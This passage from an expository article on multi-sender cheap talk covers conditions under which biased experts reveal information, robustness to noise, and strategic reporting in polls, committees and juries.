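B(θ′ + b₁, |b₁|) ∪ B(θ + b₂, |b₂|) does not cover co(Θ).

The convex hull matters because her best action is her average estimate of the state, which can fall in a gap between possible states. In one dimension, the circles become the two ranges of tempting actions described earlier, and in three dimensions they become balls.

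In the drawing, a larger bias in the same direction gives a larger circle that passes through the same point and contains the old circle. So if two biases are too large for full revelation, making them larger can't help.

When the experts' biases point in the same direction, the lower-report rule works on a set of any shape, because the reported state that lies less far in that direction is outside both circles.

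Full revelation is also possible in every direction if the biases are small compared with the set. Let D be the greatest distance between two possible states. The condition always holds if

|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ D/2.

This is because the straight line between the two states that are furthest apart has length D. The first circle covers at most 2|b₁| of the line and the second at most 2|b₂|, which together is no more than D. An expert is indifferent to actions exactly on his circle, so at least one point on the line tempts neither expert. In the budget example, the two states furthest apart are spending everything on education and spending everything on the military. They are 1.41 apart, so biases that add up to 0.7 or less never prevent full revelation.

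### A round town and a square budget

How much larger the biases can be depends on the shape of the set. Suppose a council must choose a hospital site in a circular town with a radius of 1 km. Ambrus and Takahashi show that two experts can reveal the best site if and only if neither bias is more than 1 km or both biases point in exactly the same direction.

If neither bias is more than 1 km, the council can always find a deterrent at the edge of town. It draws a diameter of the town at right angles to the line from the centre to expert 1's ideal site. Both ends of the diameter are at least 1 km from that site, so neither tempts expert 1. The ends are 2 km apart, and expert 2's circle is at most 2 km across, so at least one end doesn't tempt expert 2 either.

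Now suppose expert 1 wants the hospital 1.2 km further west than is best. If the best site is the easternmost point of the town, his ideal is 0.2 km west of the centre. The easternmost point is the site in town furthest from that ideal, so he would prefer any other. To stop him from disputing that site when it is best, the council must choose it whenever expert 2 reports it. But then expert 2 can put the hospital there whenever he likes. Suppose he wants it 100 metres further north than is best, and the best site is on the eastern edge of town, 100 metres further south than the easternmost point. His ideal is then about 5 metres from the easternmost point, so he reports that point and gets it. Even with a much smaller bias, expert 2 would gain by misreporting in some states, unless his bias pointed exactly west.

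Deterrence is easier when the set of possible states is a square, because a square has corners. Suppose the decision-maker can increase a schools budget and a hospitals budget by anything from 0 to 1 each. Full revelation is possible for biases of any size if they lie in the same quadrant, meaning the experts never want to shift the same budget in opposite directions. If both experts want more for both budgets, she can respond to any disagreement by increasing neither. The two experts in the previous section have biases of (3, 1) and (1, 2), which are in the same quadrant, so they could still reveal everything under these limits.

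If the biases lie in different quadrants, full revelation fails as soon as one expert's bias is more than 1/2 on both budgets, even if the other expert's bias is tiny. Suppose expert 1 has a bias of (0.6, 0.6). When neither budget should rise, he prefers any increase to none, so full revelation requires the decision maker to choose (0, 0) whenever expert 2 reports it. But if expert 2 has a bias of (−0.01, 0.01), he will then report (0, 0) when the state is (0.01, 0), so full revelation is impossible. Still, expert 2 wants almost the same as she does, and she would lose only 0.0002 by letting him decide.

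### Similar biases

When an expert's bias is very large, his circle is so big that the part crossing the set is almost a straight line, at right angles to his bias. He cares almost only about how far the action goes in the direction of his bias. His worst action is the last point the line touches as it slides across the set against his bias. If the line leaves the set along a straight edge, all the points on that edge are worst for him.

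Ambrus and Takahashi call two biases similar if the experts have a worst point in common. They prove that, on a closed and bounded set, experts with biases in two given directions can reveal everything at every size of bias if and only if the biases are similar. (The sentence after the theorem in the published paper swaps the two cases. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, restate the result correctly.)

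If the experts share a worst point, the receiver can choose it whenever their reports disagree. Suppose instead that they share none, and that expert 1 reports a state that is worst for expert 2 while expert 2 reports a state that is worst for expert 1. If the biases are large enough, only an expert's own worst points deter him from lying, so no action deters both. In the budget example, when each analyst wants more for his own cause, giving everything to healthcare is worst for both. They share no worst outcome when the right-wing analyst wants to take money from education, because his worst outcome is all education and the left-wing analyst's worst outcomes are those with no education spending.

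How often two biases are similar depends on the corners of the set of possible states. On a disc, each direction has its own worst point, so only identical directions are similar. On a square, each corner is the worst point for a whole quadrant of directions. Two random directions are similar a quarter of the time on a square and a third of the time on an equilateral triangle. Corners are common in budgeting, because spending on an item usually can't fall below zero. Two advisers who want more money for different things may therefore have similar biases even if they disagree about almost everything.

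### Edges and dimensions

The same rule covers a single dimension, where like-minded experts share a worst end of the scale and opposing experts don't.

Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that the limit on how biased the experts can be disappears because the set of possible states has no edges, not because it has a second dimension. Earlier work had seemed to show that the second dimension was responsible, but Battaglini's scale had ends and his plane did not. Their condition supports this conclusion, since even opposing experts can reveal everything on an endless line, where the decision-maker can always threaten an action far enough away to deter both.

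A second dimension still helps in another way. The decision maker needs threats to keep opposing experts honest on an unbounded line, but not on an unbounded plane. On bounded sets, Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is much harder to achieve if the action is required to change only slightly when the experts disagree slightly.

Even without an outer limit, a single edge can cause trouble if the decision-maker doesn't know how large the biases are. A threat works by overshooting what the experts want, and she can't be sure of overshooting a bias of unknown size. Meyer and colleagues study this case, allowing arbitrarily large biases, and solve it with a "min rule", which applies the lower-report rule separately to each expert's bias. If one expert wants more for education and the other more for the military, she gives each item the lower of the two figures they report.

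Suppose expert 1, who favours education, reports (7, 3), and expert 2, who favours the military, reports (3, 7). Under the min rule the decision maker chooses (3, 3). This is legal if the law caps total spending at 10, but not if it requires total spending of at least 10. Any choice that meets that requirement gives at least one item more than 3, and an expert with a large enough bias would lie to get that. Meyer and colleagues prove that if the min rule is unavailable after some pair of reports, no other response can secure full revelation. So when both experts want more spending, a floor on total spending can prevent full revelation by ruling out the cuts that would punish them, while a cap still allows those cuts.

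### How much she loses

If the two circles cover the whole set for one pair of states, slightly smaller circles also cover it for nearby pairs. Ambrus and Takahashi use this to show that in such cases, as in one dimension, the error in every equilibrium without randomizing stays above some minimum throughout some region of states. In the budget example with a right-wing analyst who wants to cut education, their argument implies that the decision maker's action is more than 0.1 from the best one either in every state within 0.02 of all education or in every state within 0.02 of all healthcare.

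Longer conversations can help to some extent, because with several rounds of talk a lie can lead to a random outcome, and squared losses make experts dislike risk. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the decision-maker could commit to choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss after any disagreement. A liar's expected loss would be at least 1/4, so even an expert with a bias of 0.4 would rather tell the truth and lose 0.16. In ordinary cheap talk, the decision-maker wouldn't toss the coin, because choosing 1/2 would be better for her. *Decision rules revealing commonly known events* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that an uninformed principal can infer anything that is common knowledge between two experts if each bias is less than the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the available actions. That radius is 1/2 on the scale, which matches the bound from the coin toss, and 1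 km in the round town.

Ambrus and Takahashi also put a limit on what extra rounds can achieve. The risk is greatest when the outcome is equally likely to be at either end of the set, so it adds at most D²/4 to a liar's expected loss. This reduces the radius of each circle from |b| to

√(|b|² − D²/4),

or to zero if |b| is less than D/2. If the smaller circles still cover the set for some pair of states, no number of rounds allows full revelation. On the scale from 0 to 1, this happens when the experts have equal and opposite biases of more than about 0.56. For very large biases, the reduction hardly matters. With a bias of 3, the radius falls only to 2.96. Extra rounds therefore can't rescue full revelation when the biases are large and not similar.

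Adding experts may help even when more rounds don't. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of experts grows. The experts' biases can be in any direction and comparable in size to the whole set of states, and each expert needs only two messages.

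## Noise, mistakes and implausible beliefs

In most of the models so far, both experts know the state exactly, so if their reports differ, at least one of them has lied. But real experts make small errors, so even two honest economists rarely give exactly the same forecast. A decision-maker who punishes every mismatch will mostly punish honest people.

The punishments can be severe. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, the fully revealing equilibrium described earlier requires an action of at most 0.10 or at least 0.89 after reports of 0.50 and 0.49. Experts who know θ exactly never send those reports. If their readings can be off by 0.01, honest experts will often send such reports, and the equilibrium would require the decision maker to choose something like 0.10 when θ is about 0.5. She would have no reason to do so, because once honest experts sometimes disagree, Bayes' rule applies to the disagreement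 and implies that θ is near 0.5. The threat is then no longer credible, so the experts lose their reason to be honest.

Theorists have therefore asked which equilibria would still work, at least approximately, if the experts' observations were slightly wrong. Their answers differ because they assume different kinds of error.

### A small chance of a large error

In 2002, Battaglini proposed a test in which each expert usually sees the exact state but occasionally sees a random number unrelated to it. Theorists call this replacement noise. Someone who copies a figure from the wrong row of a table makes this kind of error.

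When such errors are rare, two at once are much rarer. So if expert 1 reports 0.6 and expert 2 reports 0.4, the decision-maker believes that one report is exact and the other is an error, and she chooses an action between them. In the uniform-quadratic case with equally reliable experts, she chooses 0.5. With biases of +0.2 and −0.2, each expert can then gain by lying. When the state is 0.4, expert 1 wants 0.6, so he gains by reporting 0.6 and getting 0.5. Expert 2 gains in the same way when the state is 0.6. Trusting one expert more than the other doesn't help, because the trusted expert can then move her action further by exaggerating.

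According to Ambrus and Lu, Battaglini showed that no fully revealing equilibrium passes this test on one dimension if the experts have opposing biases above some threshold. This holds however long the scale is, although without noise a long enough scale always allows full revelation.

### Small disagreements and small responses

Ambrus and Takahashi use a different test, which they call diagonal continuity. Let y(θ₁, θ₂) be the action that results when expert 1 observes θ₁, expert 2 observes θ₂, and both follow their plans. The test requires that

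y(θ₁, θ₂) → y(θ, θ) as θ₁ → θ and θ₂ → θ.

With full revelation, the action y(θ, θ) equals θ. So if both experts observe something close to θ, the action must also be close to θ. The decision-maker can still respond harshly to large disagreements.

The test is whether small errors, which nobody in this model expects, would do the decision-maker little harm. The lower-report rule for like-minded experts and Battaglini's two questions on an unbounded plane both pass, but the threats that keep opposing experts honest on a single dimension do not.

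On a bounded set with two dimensions, the test can rule out full revelation even when the biases are tiny. In the round town with a radius of 1 km, two experts can reveal the best hospital site if neither bias is more than 1 km. Suppose expert 1 wants the hospital 100 metres further east than is best, and expert 2 wants it 100 metres further north. They report sites a metre apart on the south-western edge of town, with expert 1's site slightly further east and expert 2's slightly further north. Choosing a nearby site deters expert 1 only if it is no further east than expert 2's site, and deters expert 2 only if it is no further north than expert 1's site. All nearby sites that meet both conditions are outside the town. The nearest site in town that deters both experts is about 140 metres away, so an honest difference of one metre would move the hospital by 140 metres.

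Ambrus and Takahashi prove that the same problem arises on every bounded two-dimensional set with a smooth edge unless the experts' biases point in exactly the same direction, however small those biases are. On a square, full revelation fails the test if one expert wants more of both budgets and the other wants less of at least one.

The experts can still convey some information. For cases with at least two dimensions and biases that aren't exactly opposite, Ambrus and Takahashi construct an informative equilibrium that passes the test under mild conditions. They divide part of the set into nested shells, numbered so that both experts prefer the action for a lower-numbered shell. Each expert reports the number of the shell that contains the state, and the decision-maker believes the higher number. Neither expert can gain by understating the number alone, and the equilibrium works however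 large the biases are.

### Biases of unknown size and direction

Meyer and colleagues reach a more favourable result from assumptions that seem less favourable. Although their decision-maker is unsure of both the directions and the sizes of the biases, they prove that if any fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which small disagreements lead only to small responses. (The set of policies must have no gaps or dents, and the proof needs some technical conditions on the biases.)

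This is consistent with the negative result for the round town. The distant deterrent works there because the council knows that each expert wants to move the hospital only 100 metres. If the biases could be any size, the council couldn't rely on such a deterrent, and full revelation would be impossible with or without the test. Diagonal continuity therefore rules out equilibria that depend on the biases being small and known. According to Meyer and colleagues, full revelation in two dimensions passes the test for known biases exactly when it would be possible for arbitrarily large biases in the same directions.

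They describe what the decision-maker knows about a bias with a cone. On a flat map, this is a wedge with its point at zero. She may know, for instance, that an expert wants the hospital moved in some direction between east and north-east, but not how far. To deter every expert who fits that description from lying when the true state is θ, her response y must satisfy

b · y ≤ b · θ for every bias b in the cone.

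In words, y must be no further along than θ in any direction he might favour. The responses that meet this condition form another wedge, with its point at θ. The wedge covers 180 degrees, or half the map, if she knows the direction of his bias, but only 135 degrees if the possible directions span 45 degrees. She therefore has fewer responses that deter him when she is less sure of that direction.

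After two different reports, her response must lie in both experts' wedges. Suppose one policy, perhaps a very distant one, would deter both experts regardless of which expert sent which report. The triangle with that policy and the two reports as its corners lies inside the set of policies, because the set is convex. In two dimensions, the triangle also contains the action chosen by the min rule, which takes the lower of the two reports along each expert's preferred direction. That action is close to both reports when they are close to each other.

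In the budget example, suppose the left-wing analyst recommends 0.50 for education and 0.30 for the military, while the right-wing analyst recommends 0.49 and 0.31. The decision-maker could deter both analysts by giving everything to healthcare, but the min rule gives education 0.49 and the military 0.30, which is enough to deter them.

Whether this rule always works depends on the edge of the set. At each smooth point on the edge, one can draw an arrow pointing straight into the set. When the decision-maker knows the directions of the biases but not their sizes, full revelation is possible on two dimensions if and only if no arrow lies strictly between the two biases. Meyer and colleagues call this the local deterrence condition. It fails for the round town, because the arrow on the south-western edge points north-east, between the experts' biases of east and north. It holds in the budget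 example. Where education gets nothing, the arrow points towards more education, which is the left-wing analyst's direction and so not strictly between the two. Where the military gets nothing, the arrow likewise matches the other analyst's direction, and where healthcare gets nothing, it points away from both causes.

If she is unsure of the directions too, the condition must hold for the two possible directions that are furthest apart. A small doubt can then prevent full revelation. Suppose the left-wing analyst might also want to take a little from the military. The correct share for education is zero, and he recommends 0.30 for the military while the right-wing analyst recommends 0.31. Because the right-wing analyst may be lying, she must not go above 0.30. But if the left-wing analyst is lying, he may want the cut from 0.31 to 0.30, and she could deter him only by also cutting education,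 which is already at zero.

Meyer and colleagues show that, with more than two dimensions, full revelation is possible if and only if it would be possible for every pair of known directions in the combined cone. It is surprising that this is enough, because the receiver needs one response that works for all the directions. However, checking only the most extreme directions isn't enough in three dimensions.

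### Experts who are always slightly wrong

The tests so far start from an equilibrium in which the experts know the state and then disturb it. Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, instead starts with experts who have noisy information. He finds that full revelation is never possible, but that the outcome of one equilibrium approaches the ideal as the experts' information becomes more precise. The outcome also improves as the decision maker adds experts (see the next section).

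The decision-maker faces a trade-off between getting honest answers and averaging out errors. In the earlier example with schools and hospitals, she asks each expert only for a number that he has no reason to distort. If both experts observe the two budgets with error, she would like each of them to report both numbers, so that some of the errors cancel out. But each would distort the other number. She therefore gets only one honest reading of each, which matters less as the readings become more accurate.

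Ambrus and Lu point out that this model relies on an unbounded set of states with several dimensions and on a decision-maker who starts with no idea which states are more likely. If she did have an idea, her starting beliefs could link the two numbers and give the experts a reason to distort their answers, as in the example of ships and aircraft.

Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, considers two experts who are only partly informed. Each is either moderately or extremely biased, and this is private information. If the decision-maker is sufficiently worried about extremely biased advice, consulting one expert can be better than consulting both.

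### Almost full revelation on a long scale

Battaglini's 2002 result rules out full revelation on one dimension, but does not establish how close the experts can get to it. Ambrus and Lu show that the experts can get arbitrarily close if the scale is long enough compared with their biases and the only errors are rare replacements. The experts use a code in which neither message reveals much without the other.

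For example, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the biases are +1/40 and −1/40. The scale has ten blocks of ten cells, so each cell is 0.01 long. Expert 1 reports the position of the correct cell within its block, from 1 to 10. Expert 2 reports that position plus the block number minus 1, subtracting 10 if the result is above 10. If θ is 0.473, it is in the eighth cell of the fifth block, so expert 1 says 8 and expert 2 says 2. The table shows what happens if one of them sends a neighbouring message instead.

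| Expert 1 says | Expert 2 says | Cell | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 2 (honest) | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.475 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.565 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.38 to 0.39 | 0.385 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.575 |

Every lie moves the action by at least 0.09. Each expert wants an action at most 0.03 away from the honest one, so neither lies. The decision-maker's expected loss is about 0.0000083. This is a thousandth of what she would lose if she consulted only one of these experts, and far below the 0.0006 she would lose by letting that expert decide.

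This equilibrium doesn't need implausible beliefs, because every pair of messages identifies a cell and so Bayes' rule always determines what the receiver believes. The experts also strictly prefer honesty, so a small enough chance of replacement noise doesn't change their behaviour.

The code breaks down if the experts' readings are always slightly off. Suppose θ is very close to 0.47, the border between two cells. If expert 1's reading is just above the border and expert 2's is just below it, they say 8 and 1, and she chooses 0.375. If the readings are the other way round, they say 7 and 2, and she chooses 0.565. Expert 1 would rather risk 0.565 than 0.375, so he says 7 even when his reading is slightly above the border. Expert 2 would rather risk 0.375, so he still says 1 at such readings. Each then has a reason to switch only at an even higher reading, so the border keeps moving up. Ambrus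 and Lu use a similar example to show that the equilibrium can unravel.

They offer two remedies, which work for some kinds of continuous error. If the scale is unbounded, an impartial mediator can collect the experts' readings privately and pass them to the decision-maker if two honest experts could have sent them. If not, at least one expert has lied, and the mediator instead sends a false pair of readings based on a random number, drawn so that the liar's expected loss is infinite.

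The other remedy adds a round of talk. Expert 1 first announces where the borders between cells should be, choosing them so that expert 2's reading is certain to be in the same cell as his own. The experts then use a code like the one above. This also works on a bounded scale if the scale is long enough.

### Intervals again

*Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires an equilibrium to withstand a much wider range of errors. Everyone's strategy must remain nearly optimal under any pattern of sufficiently small errors, even if the parties disagree about the pattern. The experts must also have no reason to change their messages if the decision-maker's response to an unexpected combination of messages changes slightly.

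Except for knife-edge preferences and probabilities, the only equilibria on one dimension that pass are those in which the experts reveal which interval contains the state and only one expert changes his message at each border. Lu calls these equilibria coordination-free. If an expert misjudges which side of a border the state is on, the others have no strong reason to change what they say. The expert who switches messages at a border must be indifferent there between the actions on either side, as in the game with one expert.

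In the uniform-quadratic case, an interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it if an upward-biased expert switches at the border between them. It is shorter by four times the size of the bias if a downward-biased expert switches. Lu gives this example, with biases of +0.075 for expert 1 and −0.0525 for expert 2:

| State | Expert 1 says | Expert 2 says | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.008 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
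| 0.008 to 0.316 | 2 | 1 | 0.162 |
| 0.316 to 0.414 | 2 | 2 | 0.365 |
| 0.414 to 0.812 | 3 | 2 | 0.613 |
| 0.812 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.906 |

Her expected loss is 0.0083, half what it would be if she consulted only expert 2. Without the test, these two experts could reveal everything. Oddly, the rule also makes her loss rise very slightly if expert 2's bias shrinks to −0.05, because a fifth interval no longer fits.

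A longer scale doesn't make the intervals shrink. As in the game with one expert, indifference at each border keeps the two neighbouring actions a minimum distance apart. For all but special ratios of the biases, Lu shows that her lowest possible loss on a very long scale approaches

⅔(b₁ + |b₂|)².

That is at least 8/3 times what she would lose by delegating to the less biased expert, which is the square of that expert's bias. So on a long scale she should consult both experts if Ambrus and Lu's code works, but delegate if she can expect only a coordination-free equilibrium. If the biases are alike, Lu concludes, as Krishna and Morgan did for experts who speak in turn, that she does best to listen only to the less biased one.

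The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about which errors to consider. Lu accepts that the code would pass if the experts almost always saw the exact state, because each expert could then be nearly sure that the other's reading was in the same cell. When readings are always a little off, an expert whose reading is near a cell's border can't be sure of this, however small the errors are.

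Lu's test also rules out the lower-report rule, under which an expert loses nothing by exaggerating. An upward-biased expert will exaggerate if he suspects that the decision maker would respond to a mismatch with an action even slightly above the lower report.

### Messages that add up

Lu (2018), in a preliminary draft titled *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, narrows the set of equilibria without assuming that the experts observe the state with noise. Each expert's message must rise with the state, and a higher message must always lead to a higher action. Lu justifies the second requirement by the possibility of misunderstanding. If the decision-maker hears an unexpected combination of messages, she may think she misheard one of the experts, and she then chooses an action between those she would take under the two most likely corrections.

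The resulting equilibria are all coordination-free. If the experts can be ranked by bias, those who most want high actions reveal information only about low states, and those who most want low actions reveal information only about high states. The three-interval equilibrium described earlier for biases of −1/12 and +1/12 fits this pattern. If each expert says yes when θ is above his break point, the decision-maker only has to count the yes answers.

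Counting also prevents collusion. An expert who would gain from a higher count is already giving his highest answer, and one who would gain from a lower count is already giving his lowest, so no group can make all its members better off by changing their answers together. But the intervals can only grow and then shrink from left to right, so on a long scale the middle ones become very long and the decision maker's loss grows without limit.

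### Whether the tests are reasonable

Replacement noise is a good model of experts who read the same document and occasionally open the wrong one, but not of two forecasters, whose numbers almost always differ slightly. Even in the first case, both experts have to use the same hundred borders. Ambrus and Lu call the dimensions of their code "artificial" and recommend the code mainly for a policymaker who can propose a procedure in advance.

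Diagonal continuity is hard to object to as a minimum requirement, since few people would defend moving a hospital 140 metres because two surveys differ by one metre. But it may be too lenient, because the experts in the model don't know that errors are possible. Experts who do know may behave differently, as they do near the borders of Ambrus and Lu's cells.

Lu's 2017 test takes that into account, but it requires an equilibrium to work for every pattern of small errors, including patterns the parties know to be wrong. Forecasters, for example, often have a long record of past errors to go by. According to Ambrus and Lu, it is still an open question how much two experts can convey in one round of direct talk when everyone knows the pattern of continuous errors. The test is also of limited use with several dimensions, where Lu expects it to leave too many equilibria to describe.

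The most debatable part of Lu's test is the requirement that experts stay honest when the decision maker's response to a mismatch changes slightly. The min rule is as vulnerable to such a change as the lower-report rule, because an analyst who exaggerates the case for his own cause doesn't change the budget. But the gain from exploiting a tiny change would also be tiny, so an expert with even a slight dislike of lying would stay honest.

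## Many experts who each know a little: polls, committees and juries

People who answer a poll or sit on a jury usually have only a small part of the evidence, unlike the experts in most of the earlier models. The decision-maker therefore wants to combine many honest reports. But the more reports she combines, the less each one affects her decision, which makes it harder for a biased expert to be honest.

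### How many can be honest

Suppose a health minister wants to fund a new treatment in proportion to θ, the share of patients it helps. At first she thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each of n doctors has tried the treatment on one patient, and each saw it work with probability θ. The minister asks each doctor whether it worked.

If all the doctors are honest and k of them report a success, her best action is the average value of θ given those reports, which is

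(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One false report therefore moves her action by 1/(n + 2).

Now suppose each doctor wants funding to be b higher than is best for her. A doctor whose patient did not improve can admit it, which leaves the action b below his ideal on average. If he claims a success instead, the action ends up 1/(n + 2) − b above his ideal. Uncertainty about θ adds the same amount to his expected loss in both cases, so he is honest only if b is no larger than 1/(n + 2) − b, or

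b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

With b = 0.05, at most eight doctors can be honest. With eight, a lie moves the action by 0.1, from 0.05 below the doctor's ideal to 0.05 above it, so he gains nothing. With nine, a lie moves it by 0.091, from 0.05 below his ideal to only 0.041 above it, so he lies. The minister can still talk to a hundred doctors, but if nobody randomizes, she has to ignore all but eight of them, and the eight have to know that she is ignoring the rest.

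Her expected loss with n honest doctors is 1/(6(n + 2)). The table compares this with her loss when she consults a single expert who has the same bias but knows θ exactly.

| Bias b | Most doctors who can be honest | Her loss with those doctors | Her loss with one fully informed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.0167 | 0.0159 |
| 0.025 | 18 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
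| 0.01 | 48 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

The last two columns are almost the same, and both are close to b/3. So a crowd of barely informed doctors helps her about as much as one perfectly informed doctor with the same bias. In both cases, her loss depends on how finely the experts can communicate before they have an incentive to exaggerate.

Opposing biases don't relax the limit. A doctor who wants less funding faces the same condition with the size of his bias in place of b, whatever the other doctors want. The minister can't catch a liar by comparing the doctors' reports, because honest doctors often disagree. In Rubanov's model, many biased experts can come close to full revelation because they normally see the state itself. Battaglini's 2004 model avoids the problem because the decision maker asks each expert only about a dimension he has no reason to distort.

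Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2009), in *Strategic Information Transmission in Networks*, find the same effect among people who can talk only to those they are linked to. The more people share information with someone, the less willing each is to be honest.

### Polls

In 2008 Morgan and Stocken applied this reasoning to a policymaker who polls her constituents. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) summarises their model. Each constituent has a yes-or-no signal about the state and an ideology that may lie on either side of the policymaker's, which is the median. Everyone in the sample can answer honestly only if the sample is small and their ideologies are fairly similar.

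A large poll can still inform the policymaker, because centrists answer honestly even though extremists always give the answer that suits their side. As the poll grows, the centrists' share of the sample shrinks towards zero, but their number keeps growing. In the limit the policymaker learns the state, but only if there are enough people on both sides of her that she is not ideologically isolated.

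The approach to that limit can be very slow. Suppose the minister polls a million doctors whose biases are spread evenly from −0.2 to +0.2, and she can't tell who holds which view. By a rough calculation, only the 1.4 per cent with a bias smaller than about 0.003 in either direction, some 14,000 doctors, answer honestly. The other answers cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. Her expected loss is about 0.0014, the same as she would get from 120 honest answers.

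One answer in this poll moves her action by less than 0.0001, yet a doctor with a bias of 0.002 is still honest. The earlier condition would rule this out, but it assumed that she takes every report at face value. Here she discounts each answer because it probably comes from an extremist. A centrist knows that his own answer reflects real evidence, so he wants it to count for more than it does and has no wish to reverse it.

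Morgan and Stocken also show that standard polling statistics are biased when people answer strategically, and that the usual margins of error are wrong. In the example, if the treatment helps 70 per cent of patients, about 50.3 per cent of the million doctors will say it worked. A naive pollster would report that figure with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. Correcting for the extremists gives an estimate of about 70 per cent, but with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that make such corrections.

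Election polls are harder to interpret because candidates and other voters also react to them. As Bernhardt and colleagues explain, Meirowitz (2005) studied candidates who choose their platforms after seeing a poll. If the poll asks respondents which policy they prefer, honest answers are an equilibrium only in exceptional cases. If it asks only which candidate they prefer, the answers can convey some information, but some respondents name a candidate they won't vote for to shift the platforms. Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, find that honest answers are possible in a small electorate where voting is almost no burden. In a large electorate, or when voting is a burden, respondents misreport to influence how others vote.

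Morgan and Stocken compare a poll with a referendum on a policy that has only two options. Citizens always convey some information in the referendum but may convey none in the poll. A referendum commits the government to a counting rule, so voters don't have to worry about how a policymaker will interpret their votes, but they do have to think about when their votes would change the outcome.

### Juries

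Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. His argument assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that this may not be rational, even when all the voters want the same thing. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are split in a particular way, so a rational voter should also consider what that split suggests about the right answer.

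Unanimous juries are the best-known case. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of 12 jurors forms an independent impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. The jury convicts only if all 12 vote guilty. A juror with an impression of innocence knows that his vote matters only if the other 11 vote guilty. If he assumes that they are voting on their impressions, there are 11 impressions of guilt against his one of innocence. Ten of them remain after his cancels one out, and each multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3. The odds are

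(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1,

so he votes guilty.

If every juror reasoned this way, all 12 would vote guilty whatever they thought, and no juror could learn anything from the others' votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the equilibrium in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Jurors with an impression of guilt vote guilty, and those with an impression of innocence vote guilty just often enough to leave them indifferent between the two votes. The table applies their model to this jury. In the rows that don't require unanimity, voting honestly is an equilibrium.

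| Jurors convict if guilt is at least | Votes needed | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent likely | 7 | 3.9% | 11.8% |
| 50 per cent likely | 12 | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| 90 per cent likely | 8 | 0.9% | 27.6% |
| 90 per cent likely | 12 | 0.5% | 86.5% |

With the lower standard of proof, juries convict five times as many innocent people under unanimity as under a simple majority, although people usually defend unanimity as a protection for the innocent. Enlarging the jury doesn't help under unanimity, where the share of innocent people convicted approaches 23 per cent. Under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both disappear as the jury grows. With the stricter standard, a 12-person jury convicts slightly fewer innocent people under unanimity than under the eight-vote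 rule, but it acquits most of the guilty. So the argument that unanimity wastes evidence is stronger than the argument that it harms innocent defendants.

People do vote this way in experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which used groups of three and six, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction under unanimity even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual votes better than group verdicts.

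### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Peter Coughlan, 1997) adds this discussion to the model, along with the possibility of a mistrial when the jury can't agree. With either addition, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then does better than any other rule.

If all 12 jurors have the same standard of proof, a straw poll before the vote helps. Once they announce their impressions, they all have the same evidence and want the same verdict. No juror gains by lying, because a lie could only lead to a verdict he likes less. They can then vote together, so even a jury that must be unanimous makes only the errors in the first row of the table.

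Jurors with different standards may not be so frank. Suppose 11 jurors will convict if guilt is more likely than not, but the twelfth will convict only if it is at least 90 per cent likely. Seven impressions of guilt against five of innocence make guilt 84 per cent likely, and eight against four make it 97 per cent likely. The strict juror will therefore block a conviction unless the straw poll shows at least eight for guilt. A lenient juror with an impression of innocence can change the verdict only if exactly seven others have an impression of guilt. He would then want to convict on the true count of seven to five, but the strict juror would refuse. If he claims an impression of guilt, the count becomes eight to four and the jury convicts. He therefore lies, and the strict juror has no reason to trust the straw poll.

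If the strict juror required only 80 per cent, all 12 would convict at a count of seven and could be honest. The jurors' standards can differ, but they have to lead to the same verdict on the same evidence. If seven votes were enough to convict, the juror who insists on 90 per cent couldn't block a verdict. He would have a reason to hide an impression of guilt, but the other 11 could be honest with each other, so the jury would lose only one juror's evidence.

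Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved a general version of this in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). Under unanimity, jurors can share everything only if they all know they would agree after pooling their evidence. Majority rule sometimes allows full sharing even when jurors are unsure about each other's preferences. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen told the writer Susannah Chen that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

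Gerardi and Yariv's *Deliberative Voting* (2007) shows that if people can talk before they vote, the same set of outcomes is possible under every voting rule that doesn't require unanimity for either option. After the discussion, they can all vote for the option it points to, and then no single voter can change the result, whether the rule requires seven votes or eleven. Unanimity is an exception because one person can always block. The result is only about what is possible, since it relies on people going along with a verdict they dislike because their own vote makes no difference. It also doesn't imply that the discussion will be honest.

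### Petitions and protests

Someone who signs a petition is in a similar position to a juror, except that the person who reads the petition hasn't promised to follow any rule. She looks at the number of signatures and does what she thinks best. Battaglini's *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017) studies this problem. Levit and Malenko (2011) analysed a similar one, in which shareholders advise a manager through a nonbinding vote.

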